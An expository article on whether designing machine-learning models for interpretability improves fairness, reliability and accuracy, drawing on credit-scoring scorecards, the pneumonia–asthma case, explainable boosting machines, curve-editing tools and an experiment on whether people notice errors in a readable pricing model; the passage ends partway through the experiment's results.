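# Does designing models for interpretability make them fairer, more reliable and more accurate?

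## What designing for interpretability means and how its effects are measured

A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. A bank's credit model, for instance, uses what the bank knows about an applicant to estimate the probability of default. A person can follow the whole calculation of some models on paper, but others use hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights in calculations that nobody can follow.

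Interpretability by design means constraining a model during development so that people can follow how it computes its predictions. The common alternative is to leave the model unconstrained and use a separate method to explain its predictions after it is built. These post-hoc explanations may not match what the model does. The model remains a black box, meaning that people cannot follow its computation, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret.

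### One refusal, explained twice

A refused loan shows the difference. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released about 10,000 anonymised applications for home-equity credit lines for a public competition. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe the data: 23 inputs per applicant, and a record of whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years. *FasterRisk* (2022), a paper on an algorithm that fits very short scorecards, includes this card for the same data:

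| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| External risk estimate of 79 or less | +3 |
| External risk estimate of 70 or less | +3 |
| 12 or fewer satisfactory credit accounts | +2 |
| Months since last credit inquiry: 0 or less | +2 |
| Months since last credit inquiry: missing (coded −8) | −4 |

The points add up to a score that corresponds to a risk of default: 13.2% at 0, 32.0% at 3, 50.0% at 5, and 75.5% at 8.

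An applicant with an external risk estimate of 68, ten satisfactory accounts and no very recent inquiry scores 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, which corresponds to a risk of 75.5%. A bank that lends only below 50% would turn the applicant down. The reasons are the three lines that added points, and the applicant can work out from them what would have changed the decision. An estimate of 71 would lower the score to 5, still just high enough for a refusal. With three more satisfactory accounts as well, the score would fall to 3 and the bank would approve the loan. However, the card doesn't show how the external risk estimate was calculated, and its name suggests that it is a score computed by somebody else.

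Now suppose the bank uses a gradient-boosted model, which consists of several hundred small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. American law still requires the bank to give the applicant specific reasons on request, and these must be factors that the model actually scored. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), discussing a similar rule of the Reserve Bank of India, lists what a bank might offer: the input that a local approximation ranks highest, the change that would have reversed the decision, or a sentence that a loan officer writes afterwards. Research on credit scoring mostly studies two post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025). LIME fits a simple model to cases close to the applicant's and takes the reasons from that model. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game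 theory to divide the score among the inputs, averaging what each input adds over every order in which they could enter.

The bank then has to make choices that the model does not settle. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method assigns 2 each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice.

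The main reason given for a model's decision can also depend on the comparison group. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) shows this with simulated credit records. When one refused applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the leading reason for the refusal was delinquency. Using the same model but comparing the same applicant with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories changed the leading reason to revolving credit.

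Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the objection more general in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). She argues that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would itself be the model, and nobody would need the black box. So a simpler explanation has to be wrong somewhere. Scorecards share some of this problem, because a bank must compare an applicant's points with somebody else's to rank the reasons behind the score, and US rules allow more than one comparison. But anyone can check the score itself by adding up the points on the card.

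### The constraint, written down

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the design task as an optimisation problem. From a family F of candidate models, choose the f that minimises

(1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × Penalty(f), subject to Constraint(f)

Here z₁ to zₙ are the training cases, the loss measures prediction error, and C sets how much error the developer will accept in exchange for a more readable model. In Rudin's version, the penalty is the number of conditions in the model. With C at 0.01, a condition is added only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. A constraint can also rule out some models altogether, for example by allowing only whole-number points or by requiring that the predicted risk never fall as missed payments rise. For data in tables, the usual choice involves sparsity, which means using few inputs, rules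 or non-zero weights.

### Three claims

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) made the mildest claim for such models. They argued that explanations are needed when people cannot write down everything they want from a system. For example, nobody can list every situation in which a model might fail, or every way in which a credit model might discriminate. If people can inspect a model's reasoning, they can check it for fairness and for reliability, which here means keeping up performance when inputs or parameters vary. Doshi-Velez and Kim did not claim that a readable model is fairer.

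Rudin went much further, arguing that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and that it is a "myth" that these must be less accurate. Part of the evidence comes from a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, where algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. The claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful inputs. Rudin and colleagues concede that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, particularly in very small models, but they deny that interpretability reduces accuracy in general. That makes the claim hard to refute, since a developer who loses accuracy under one definition of interpretability can move to a looser one.

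Breiman (2001) gives the classic statement of the opposing view in *Statistical Modeling*: "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." Leo Breiman was a statistician who helped to invent CART, a standard method for growing a single decision tree, and then developed random forests, which take a vote among many trees. The forest was more accurate than the single tree on all ten datasets he compared. It reduced the error from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% for breast cancer, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for diabetes.

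In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that Breiman's idea of a simple model included little beyond linear formulas and CART trees. Additive models, which sum a separate function of each input, predict much better than linear models, and so do trees that a modern computer has optimised as a whole. A more complex model can improve accuracy only a little when the outcome is partly random given the inputs, as with loan defaults, but a lot when the input determines the label, as in a photograph of a chair. The letters and the diabetes data fit that pattern.

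One of Breiman's examples also supports the case for interpretable models. On data from 155 hepatitis patients, a random forest had an error of 12.3% and logistic regression 17.4%. A forest that used a single input, which anyone could print as a curve, had an error of 14.3%. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) still describes two camps in this debate.

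Breiman also supplied the idea behind the main theoretical argument against him. He noticed that many quite different models often have nearly the same error, and named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set collects those models:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

L is the average loss, f* is the best model in the family F, and ε is a small margin. If the best model is wrong on 20% of cases and ε is one percentage point, every model in F with an error rate of up to 21% belongs to the set. Rudin argues that a large set probably contains a readable model, and later theorems give conditions under which it does.

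The same fact should make readers careful about what they conclude from a readable model. *FasterRisk* includes several five-line cards that predict whether a person will open a bank account after a marketing call. Three of them have nearly equal training losses (9352.39, 9352.39 and 9352.86), but the line with the most weight is an employment indicator in the first, the rate of change in employment in the second, and an interest rate in the third. All three cards are easy to read, yet a reader could come away from each with a different explanation of why people open an account.

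### Two routes to a benefit

If a readable model turns out fairer, more reliable or more accurate than a black box, this can have come about in two ways.

One possibility is that the constraint itself changed the predictions, whether or not anybody read the model. The loan card uses three of the 23 inputs. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, about 3% of applicants have an error in at least one of those three, against about 21% for a model that uses all 23. Rudin makes this argument about long questionnaires in criminal justice. The constraint can also do harm, for instance by dropping an input that would have identified people in a minority group who were likely to repay.

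The other is that people read the model, found a fault and repaired it. The loan card may have such a fault. Because the data code a missing inquiry date as −8, an applicant without one gets both the +2 and the −4, and is two points better off than somebody whose last inquiry was a year ago. There may be a good reason for this, but a loan officer would want to know it. The gains in the New York project came from people finding and repairing faults in this way.

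The two routes need different tests. Comparing two finished models on a fixed dataset tests only the constraint. A visible flaw helps only if someone looks for it, so a test of reading and repair has to show that people notice the fault and that the model is better after they change it. Ideally, a second group would attempt the same task with a black box and a post-hoc explanation. A benchmark in which a scorecard loses half a point of accuracy is therefore not evidence for or against Doshi-Velez and Kim's claim.

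### Measuring accuracy, fairness and reliability

The usual measure of how accurately a model ranks cases is the AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model predicts default risks of 76% and 41% for two borrowers who defaulted, and 13%, 32% and 50% for three who repaid. The defaulter has the higher predicted risk in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Adding two more borrowers who repaid, both easy cases with a predicted risk of 7%, raises the AUC to 9/10, although the model is the same. Rudin and colleagues mention a medical model whose reported AUC was inflated in this way.

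Group fairness means equality between groups of a chosen statistic, and a lot depends on which one. Suppose a lender scores 100 applicants from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 70 | 60 |
| Would repay, but refused | 14 | 18 |
| Would default | 30 | 40 |
| Would default, and refused | 26 | 37 |
| Approved in total | 60 | 45 |

The approval-rate ratio is 45/60, or 0.75, where 1 would mean equal approval rates. The false positive rate is the share of good payers whom the lender wrongly treats as defaulters. It is 14/70, or 20%, in group A and 18/60, or 30%, in group B. A model is calibrated if, among cases given a risk of p, a share p have the outcome. If 20 people in each group get a risk of 40%, and 8 of them default in group A but 11 in group B, the model is calibrated for A and understates the risk for B. When groups default at different rates, a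 model generally cannot equalise all of these measures at once. A lender usually sees repayment only on the loans it made, as Sudjianto and Burakov point out, so the false positive rate among applicants is an estimate.

One common test of reliability is a perturbation, a small change to an input or to the training data made to see how much the prediction changes. On the loan card, an applicant with ten satisfactory accounts and no recent inquiry has a predicted risk of 50.0% if the external risk estimate is anywhere from 71 to 79, but 75.5% if it is 70. A short scorecard is therefore easy to read but unstable near its cut-offs. Trees can also be sensitive to small changes in their training data. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the cases, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error.

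The other test measures how much a model's loss, such as its error rate, grows under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If a scorecard's error rises from 20% at one bank to 26% at another, and a black box's rises from 18% to 27%, the black box is more accurate at the first bank but less accurate at the second. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) imitate such shifts in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* by choosing test cases that differ from the training cases.

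### Interpretability itself has no agreed measure

None of these numbers measures how readable a model is. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that researchers relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of test. In the most demanding, experts do their real task with the model. In a less demanding one, lay people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output for a new input. The least demanding involves no people and counts something, such as rules, tree nodes or non-zero weights. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025), Merry, Riddle and Warren still found no consistent definition or test. Their own proposal requires that somebody be able to give a verified account of every part of the model and of how the parts combine. They add that a model can meet this requirement and still be wrong about the world.

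Most large comparisons use the counts. Billa and colleagues do so because they see no objective way to compare interpretability across different kinds of model. It is hard to say, for example, whether a tree with ten leaves is easier to read than a formula with six terms. Counts can also mislead within one kind of model. *Clarity* (2026) examines image classifiers that work through concepts people have names for. It reports that some models with similar scores for detecting those concepts differed widely in how many they used and how often these were right. As Rudin and colleagues note, sparsity in the raw input is the wrong measure for photographs, because a classifier that used only a few pixels would be sparse but not interpretable.

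## Pneumonia risk: reading a model to find bias in hospital data

In the mid-1990s several American institutions tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The models estimated each patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. This would save money and be safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

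*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on a second they led by about 0.02. Another method produced if-then rules, which were less accurate but could be read by people. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients.

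Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the rule matched the data because hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would send asthmatics home without the care that had kept such patients alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without the asthmatics or without the asthma input, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also look like low-risk patients because they get aggressive treatment. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had the same fault, but they could change its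 weight on asthma from negative to zero or positive.

The researchers found the fault in one model but chose to use another. Once they had seen the problem with asthma in a readable model, they could have fixed it in any of the models. They argued against the neural network because they suspected it had other faults, but they never established that it did.

### The comparison in 2015

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset, which has 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. Of those patients, 10.86% died. They also trained models to predict which patients a hospital would readmit within 30 days of discharge, using 3,956 inputs, with 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing. The table gives each model's AUC on the test patients.

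| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairwise terms scored best for pneumonia and matched boosted trees for readmission. The differences for pneumonia are small, and the table doesn't include a neural network. If the networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, they scored about 0.86, roughly the same as the additive model. Nobody reports an additive model for the other pneumonia dataset, where the network had led by 0.09.

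Part of the additive model's lead over logistic regression came from how it handled numbers such as age. For logistic regression, medical experts had divided each number into ranges, such as ages 64–68 and 69–72. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

### How the model is fitted

In an additive model for a yes-or-no outcome, the separate functions of the inputs add up to the log-odds of the probability p:

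log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The intercept β₀ sets the overall level of risk. Each fⱼ is a shape function, a curve that shows how one input raises or lowers the score. The last sum contains a few terms for pairs of inputs, which people can view as heat maps. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms. The version that Caruana and colleagues used, which builds the curves from small decision trees, is now called the explainable boosting machine, or EBM.

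The fitting starts with every curve flat at zero, so each patient has the same predicted risk of 10.9%. The algorithm then calculates how far this prediction is from each patient's outcome, which gives an error of +0.891 for a patient who died and −0.109 for one who survived. Next it fits a small tree to these errors using only the first input, say age. Suppose the tree splits the patients at 70, and 15% of the older ones died. Their average error is about +0.04, so the algorithm raises the age curve for patients over 70 by a small fraction of the amount needed to remove that error. It recalculates the errors and does the same with the second input, then the third. After the last input, it returns to age and repeats the cycle until predictions for patients held out of the training stop improving. Each tree uses only one input, so all the trees for age add up to a single curve with many small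 steps.

At each step, ordinary boosting picks whichever input reduces the error most, so a strong input can absorb the signal of a weaker one correlated with it. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared this with boosting that takes the inputs in turn. They found that taking turns spreads the effects over more inputs, which makes a modest effect like that of asthma more likely to show up in its own curve.

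The algorithm adds pairs of inputs after fitting the single curves. The 46 inputs form 1,035 possible pairs, far too many to include, so it holds those curves fixed, calculates the remaining errors, and uses a quick approximation to rank the pairs by how well each would predict those errors. It then fits only the top pairs by boosting. For pneumonia, cross-validation (testing each choice on patients left out of the fitting) led to ten pairs. One of them, age and cancer, captures a pattern that two separate curves could not. Risk rises with age in patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest, perhaps because they have had the disease since childhood.

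Caruana and colleagues fitted the model to 100 random resamples of the patients, averaged the results, and used their spread as error bars. They also shifted each curve so that its average over the training patients was zero. A value above zero then means above-average risk, and deleting a curve doesn't change the overall level of risk.

### One patient's score

This example uses an 86-year-old with asthma and a fever above 41.5 °C, and assumes that all the other inputs contribute nothing. Caruana and colleagues give the values for age and fever. The value for asthma comes from *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, in which Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar model to the same data and found that a history of asthma reduced the odds of death by 20%. That makes the value the logarithm of 0.8, or −0.22.

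| Term | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Intercept (10.86% of patients died) | −2.11 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Fever above 41.5 °C | +1.00 |
| History of asthma | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.98 |

The probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^0.98), or 27%. Without the asthma term, the total is −0.76 and the probability is 32%. A hospital that admitted only patients above 30% would therefore turn this patient away because of their asthma. For a patient under 50 with the same fever and asthma, the age term would be −0.27 instead of +0.35, and the risk would be about 17%.

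Reading a model in this way is practical for the pneumonia model, which has 56 terms. The readmission model has 4,456, too many graphs for anyone to study. Caruana and colleagues instead looked at three patients and sorted the terms by how much they added to each patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% risk of readmission, the top six terms were all drugs, mostly for cancer or its side effects. Together they added 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by more than four. A doctor can learn a lot about a patient from such a list, but it is a poor way to search for faults in the model, because a bad curve that matters only to a few unusual patients will go unnoticed until somebody looks at one of them.

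### Reading and editing a curve

The age curve for pneumonia is flat up to about 50, crosses zero at about 70, and reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. It jumps slightly at 67 and 86, and the risk appears to fall above 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and the accompanying changes in health insurance might explain the jump at 67. They doubt that the fall after 100 is real, since the data contain very few patients that old.

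*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for editing such curves on screen. The researchers used it with a physician to repair this model. They first set the risk of patients over 100 equal to that of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool. It turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer on average.

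Next, Wang and colleagues replaced the jump at age 86 with a straight line from 81 to 87. The predicted probability of death had risen by 4.89% between 86 and 87, which could make patients a little younger than that look safer than they were. Finally, they set the asthma term to zero. They call this edit conservative because asthmatics should probably have a higher risk than average. The data can't show how much higher, since they record outcomes for asthmatics who got intensive care.

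The same team edited a model, based on data from 26,564 young patients at a large hospital, that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104 °F. The physician suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether drugs would bring the fever down before treating for sepsis, and flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk. For fast breathing, the team made the predicted risk rise with the breathing rate but changed the curve as little as possible. They did not use a straight line because it would have removed a plateau where many children have asthma or bronchiolitis (an infection of the small airways) rather than sepsis.

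These edits depend on values as well as medical knowledge. The physician preferred false alarms to missed cases of sepsis, and kept a sudden rise in risk at very high blood pressures even though the readings were probably errors. Wang and colleagues would make different edits to a model for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm. They also tried the tool on seven data scientists, using a loan model that rated applicants with almost no debt as riskier than those with a little. Five thought the pattern made sense, but two of them removed it anyway. One of them worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

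The people who made the medical edits were looking for faults and had an expert with them, which made faults much easier to find than they will be for most people reading a model.

### Treatment effects and round numbers

Like asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were misleading inputs. Caruana and colleagues found that both lowered the predicted risk of death, an effect the original project had missed. Lengerich and colleagues put the reduction in the odds at 18% for chronic lung disease and more than 30% for chest pain. Patients with these conditions may see a doctor sooner and get more aggressive treatment.

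Lengerich and colleagues then looked systematically for such patterns in four datasets. One was the pneumonia data, from 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The others were three versions of MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. These versions had 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays.

Lengerich and colleagues started from a simple account of how treatment shapes a risk curve. In it, the risk without treatment rises smoothly with some blood value, and doctors start treatment at a round number. If that threshold is too high and doctors follow it strictly, risk climbs up to the threshold and then drops sharply, because only the patients above it get treatment. If doctors follow it loosely, the curve has a hump instead of a sharp drop. To detect drops, the researchers tested whether a curve with a step fitted the patients' outcomes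 better than the same curve with a straight line in place of the step. When they searched for changes of direction, they looked only for humps, because a valley usually marks the healthy range.

Sodium in the blood is one of the clearest examples. Mortality rose as sodium went above 145 mEq/L, as doctors would expect, but fell above 150. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. The latest version of MIMIC also records treatments, which show that doctors gave more water and electrolytes once sodium reached about 150. Creatinine, which builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, has a similar pattern. Risk was highest at 3–5 mg/dL and lower above that, while the use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. A model trained on these records would rank some of the sickest patients as safer than moderately ill ones.

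The authors also suggest that if the treatment works so well for the sickest patients, perhaps doctors should give it to others earlier. Some of the distortions shrank over the decades covered by MIMIC. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out, although one at 80 remained and the creatinine hump grew.

A jump in risk at a round number can come from the model rather than from treatment. In an earlier version of MIMIC, Chang and colleagues found dips in risk at systolic blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225, and attributed them to the thresholds that physicians use. They later ran an experiment that kept the real patients' inputs but generated the deaths from a smooth curve. The tree-based models still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225, two of the three places where the researchers had seen an effect of treatment. The sodium and creatinine findings are stronger because the treatment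 records change at about the same levels as the risk.

### Missing values and wrong entries

Some oddities come from how hospitals record data. In the pneumonia data, a heart rate of 0 means that nobody measured it or that somebody assumed it was normal, and 91% of patients have a 0. When Caruana and colleagues investigated the strange shape of the heart-rate curve, they found no recorded values between 40 and 120. The curve in that range is therefore not based on any patients, but the model would still use it to make predictions if a hospital started to enter normal heart rates.

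Filling the gaps with an average causes a different problem. MIMIC includes a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood, which doctors often skip for healthier patients. The missing values had been filled in with the average, 332. Chang and colleagues found a sharp drop in mortality at exactly 332, because many fairly healthy patients had been assigned that number. Trees could isolate the drop, but a model made of smooth curves could not, so it underestimated the risk of patients with real values between 300 and 600. In his 2022 talk *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises giving missing values their own code instead of filling them in before training an EBM.

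Wrong entries can also affect comparisons between hospitals. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (van Schaik, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examines a model used to rate intensive-care units by comparing actual deaths with predicted deaths. One input is the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 for an unresponsive patient to 15 for a fully responsive one. Staff cannot score a heavily sedated patient properly, and some units enter a 3, which makes the patient appear close to death in the data.

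The team compared an older model with a new additive model trained on the same data and inputs. They counted a prediction as a false positive if it put the risk of death above 5% for a patient who survived.

| Units, by how often they record a score of 3 | False positive rate, older model | False positive rate, additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Often (top 5%) | 35.6% | 17.8% |
| In between | 27.7% | 16.7% |
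| Rarely (bottom 5%) | 15.4% | 9.8% |

The rate halved in the units that often record a 3, but it fell everywhere because the new model was better overall (AUC 0.923, up from 0.882). The gap between units narrowed less, with the highest rate going from 2.3 times the lowest to 1.8 times. In the units that often record a 3, the new model also identified slightly fewer of the patients who died (89.0%, down from 91.5%).

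This result is hard to credit to interpretability. The developers had designed the new model to withstand errors in the records, so its additive form may have had little to do with the improvement. Van Schaik and colleagues also treated both models as black boxes when they checked fairness. They found the disparity by comparing error rates between groups of units, which anyone can do with any model if they think of the right groups. The same check showed little difference by sex or race. The AUC ranged from 0.922 to 0.934 across racial groups, although race was not an input.

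### Why a repaired model can score worse

The usual way to test a model is to hold back some of the patients and see how well it predicts what happened to them. This test can't properly judge the asthma repair, because the asthmatics in the test data also got intensive care. For an asthmatic whose other inputs are all average, the original model gives a risk of about 8.9% and the repaired model gives 10.9%. Few such patients died in the test data, so the original model will score better, and a developer who chose by test score would choose the faulty one.

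Caruana answers that whether a model is correct depends on its use. The original model is right for a health insurer that wants to know how many asthmatics will die under the care they normally get. But a doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it. Wang and colleagues likewise treat accuracy on the test data as secondary and say the real test is how an edited model performs in use. This is reasonable, but it removes the simplest check on a bad edit. If a drop in test accuracy doesn't count against an edit, the case for the edit depends on the judgement of whoever made it.

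Caruana advises keeping a suspect input such as asthma in the training, letting the model become as biased as it can, and then deleting or editing the term. Some data scientists instead leave such inputs out; one of the seven who tried GAM Changer said that they removed inputs whose curves looked wrong. The pneumonia data also record wheezing and chronic lung disease, which asthmatics are more likely to have. If the training leaves out asthma, the curves for these inputs can take over part of its effect, and then there is no asthma term to find or delete. Chang and colleagues make the same point about race, whose effect can move into an input such as the zip code.

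The advice works best when most of the effect ends up in the suspect term. But EBMs cycle through the inputs during training so that correlated inputs share an effect. Some of the benefit of intensive care may therefore be in the curve for chronic lung disease, and it will stay there after somebody deletes the asthma term. Anyone editing the model has to check the related curves too.

### Different curves from the same data

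Correlated inputs cause a more general difficulty, which Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, set out mathematically. Suppose that some function of one input is nearly equal to a sum of functions of the others:

hᵢ(xᵢ) ≈ Σ hⱼ(xⱼ), summed over the other inputs j

Then we can add any multiple of hᵢ to the curve for xᵢ and subtract the same multiple of hⱼ from the curve for each other xⱼ. The predictions hardly change, but the curves can look completely different, and we can't tell from the data which set is right.

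They illustrate this with simulated data in which the outcome depends directly on three inputs, X₁, X₅ and X₆. X₅ is the square of another input, X₃, plus a little noise. A model that used the three correct inputs had a typical error of 0.528, compared with 0.539 for one that used X₃ instead of X₅. Somebody who read the second model's curves would conclude that the outcome depends directly on X₃. This matters if the aim is to find bias in the data, though it may not matter much if the aim is only to automate a decision. They recommend that experts look at several good models instead of one.

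The fitting method also affects whether a model reveals bias. Chang and colleagues fitted two additive models to records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, one with smooth curves and the other with boosted trees that always picked the strongest input. The models had nearly the same AUC (0.743 and 0.745), but the first showed a strong effect of race on the predicted risk of reoffending and the second showed none. A person who read only the second model might well conclude that the data were free of racial bias.

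In the pneumonia data too, accuracy did not show which curves were right. The EBM, the smooth curves and a third method, which penalises changes in the curve and so produces flat stretches, all had AUCs of 0.852 or 0.853. To see which method recovers the true curves, Chang and colleagues kept the patients' inputs and generated new outcomes from five kinds of known curve. They scored each method on each kind from 0 (the worst of those tested) to 100 (the best) and recorded its lowest score. The flat-stretch method got 64.4, the EBM 40.0 and the smooth curves 3.6. Chang and colleagues still recommend tree-based models such as the EBM, because these did well across all their tests.

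Models that use few inputs can also lose accuracy for small groups. An input that matters only to people with a rare disease does little for the overall score, so a sparse method is likely to ignore it. Chang and colleagues tested this on 1994 US census records by comparing the EBM with the sparser version that always picks the strongest input. The task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The sparser model's loss was 5.3% higher overall and 5.2% higher for white people, but 19% higher for the 271 people in the smallest racial category. Among the Florida defendants, its loss was 6.5% higher for Asian people but 2.3% lower for Native Americans. Those groups had only 31 and 11 members, so these figures are weak evidence. The census result is better evidence, and it counts against the very short scorecards that are easiest to read.

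### Edited models in hospitals

Few of these models have gone through a full inspection by doctors. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, describe one that did, at the University Hospital Münster in Germany. They used data from 15,589 intensive-care stays to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. To keep the inspection manageable, they limited the EBM to at most 80 curves for single inputs and 20 pairs of inputs. Two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed in advance on what would count as a problem, reviewed every curve, and removed the ones they judged unsound. The final model used 67 inputs.

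The inspection reduced accuracy only slightly. The final model had an AUC of 0.680, compared with 0.681 for a version with 80 single curves before the inspection and 0.665 for gradient-boosted trees. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure better suited to rare outcomes, fell from 0.130 to 0.119, which is within the variation between runs. The team also tried the approach on MIMIC, where the EBM scored slightly lower than the boosted trees (0.760 against 0.772). They trained both models again on the new data, so this result shows that the method works at another hospital, but not that the inspected model does.

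None of this shows whether patients did better. Hegselmann and colleagues measured how well the edited model predicted readmissions, using records from the same hospital whose data had helped cause its faults. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt their edited sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance over time, but their paper has no results from that. More recent work does not show whether patients benefit either. *Explainable Boosting Machine in Sepsis Prediction Using Platelet Metabolomics* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.864 for an EBM (confidence interval 0.736 to 1.000), but the study, described as exploratory, covered only 39 people at a single centre. Lengerich and colleagues say that prospective studies, which follow new patients forward in time, are needed to establish how treatment thresholds affect outcomes. The asthma edit needs the same kind of study, because the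 old records contain few asthmatics whom a hospital treated as low-risk.

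## Experiments on whether people notice errors in a model they can read

Doctors found the asthma error because they knew the disease. Case histories like that one record only the faults that people found. To measure how often people miss faults, experimenters plant one in a model, or choose a case where they know the model is badly wrong, and count how many people react.

### Apartment prices with and without the formula

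Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. The participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with the help of a linear model. In its shorter version the model used two inputs:

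price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw this formula, and others saw only the price it produced. A longer version used eight inputs, and again only some participants saw the coefficients. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded price in almost every case, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

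The formula's obvious weakness is that it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, of which $700,000 is for the second and third bathrooms. They also used a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the formula prices at $1,190,000 but which had sold for $649,000.

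In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would predict before they saw its prediction. People shown the two-input formula did better than the other groups by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. But people shown the eight-input formula did worst, even worse than those who saw no formula.

Being able to predict the model didn't make people follow it more closely. On ten ordinary apartments, people with the two-input formula set their own prices about as far from the model's as people with the eight-input black box did (p = 0.5). The experiment was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had used the model's prices unchanged.

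For the three-bathroom apartment, participants needed to move their estimates away from the model's price. People who could see the formula did this less than people with the black-box model. The table gives the gap between the two groups, calculated from the reported test statistics.

| Experiment | People compared | What they did before the final estimate | Gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
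| 1. New York prices | 998 | Guessed the model's price | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices scaled down to US levels | 598 | Guessed the model's price | 0.34 |
| 3. New York prices | 802 | Gave their own price before meeting the model | 0.01 |
| 4. No warning | 397 | Saw the model's price | 0.37 |
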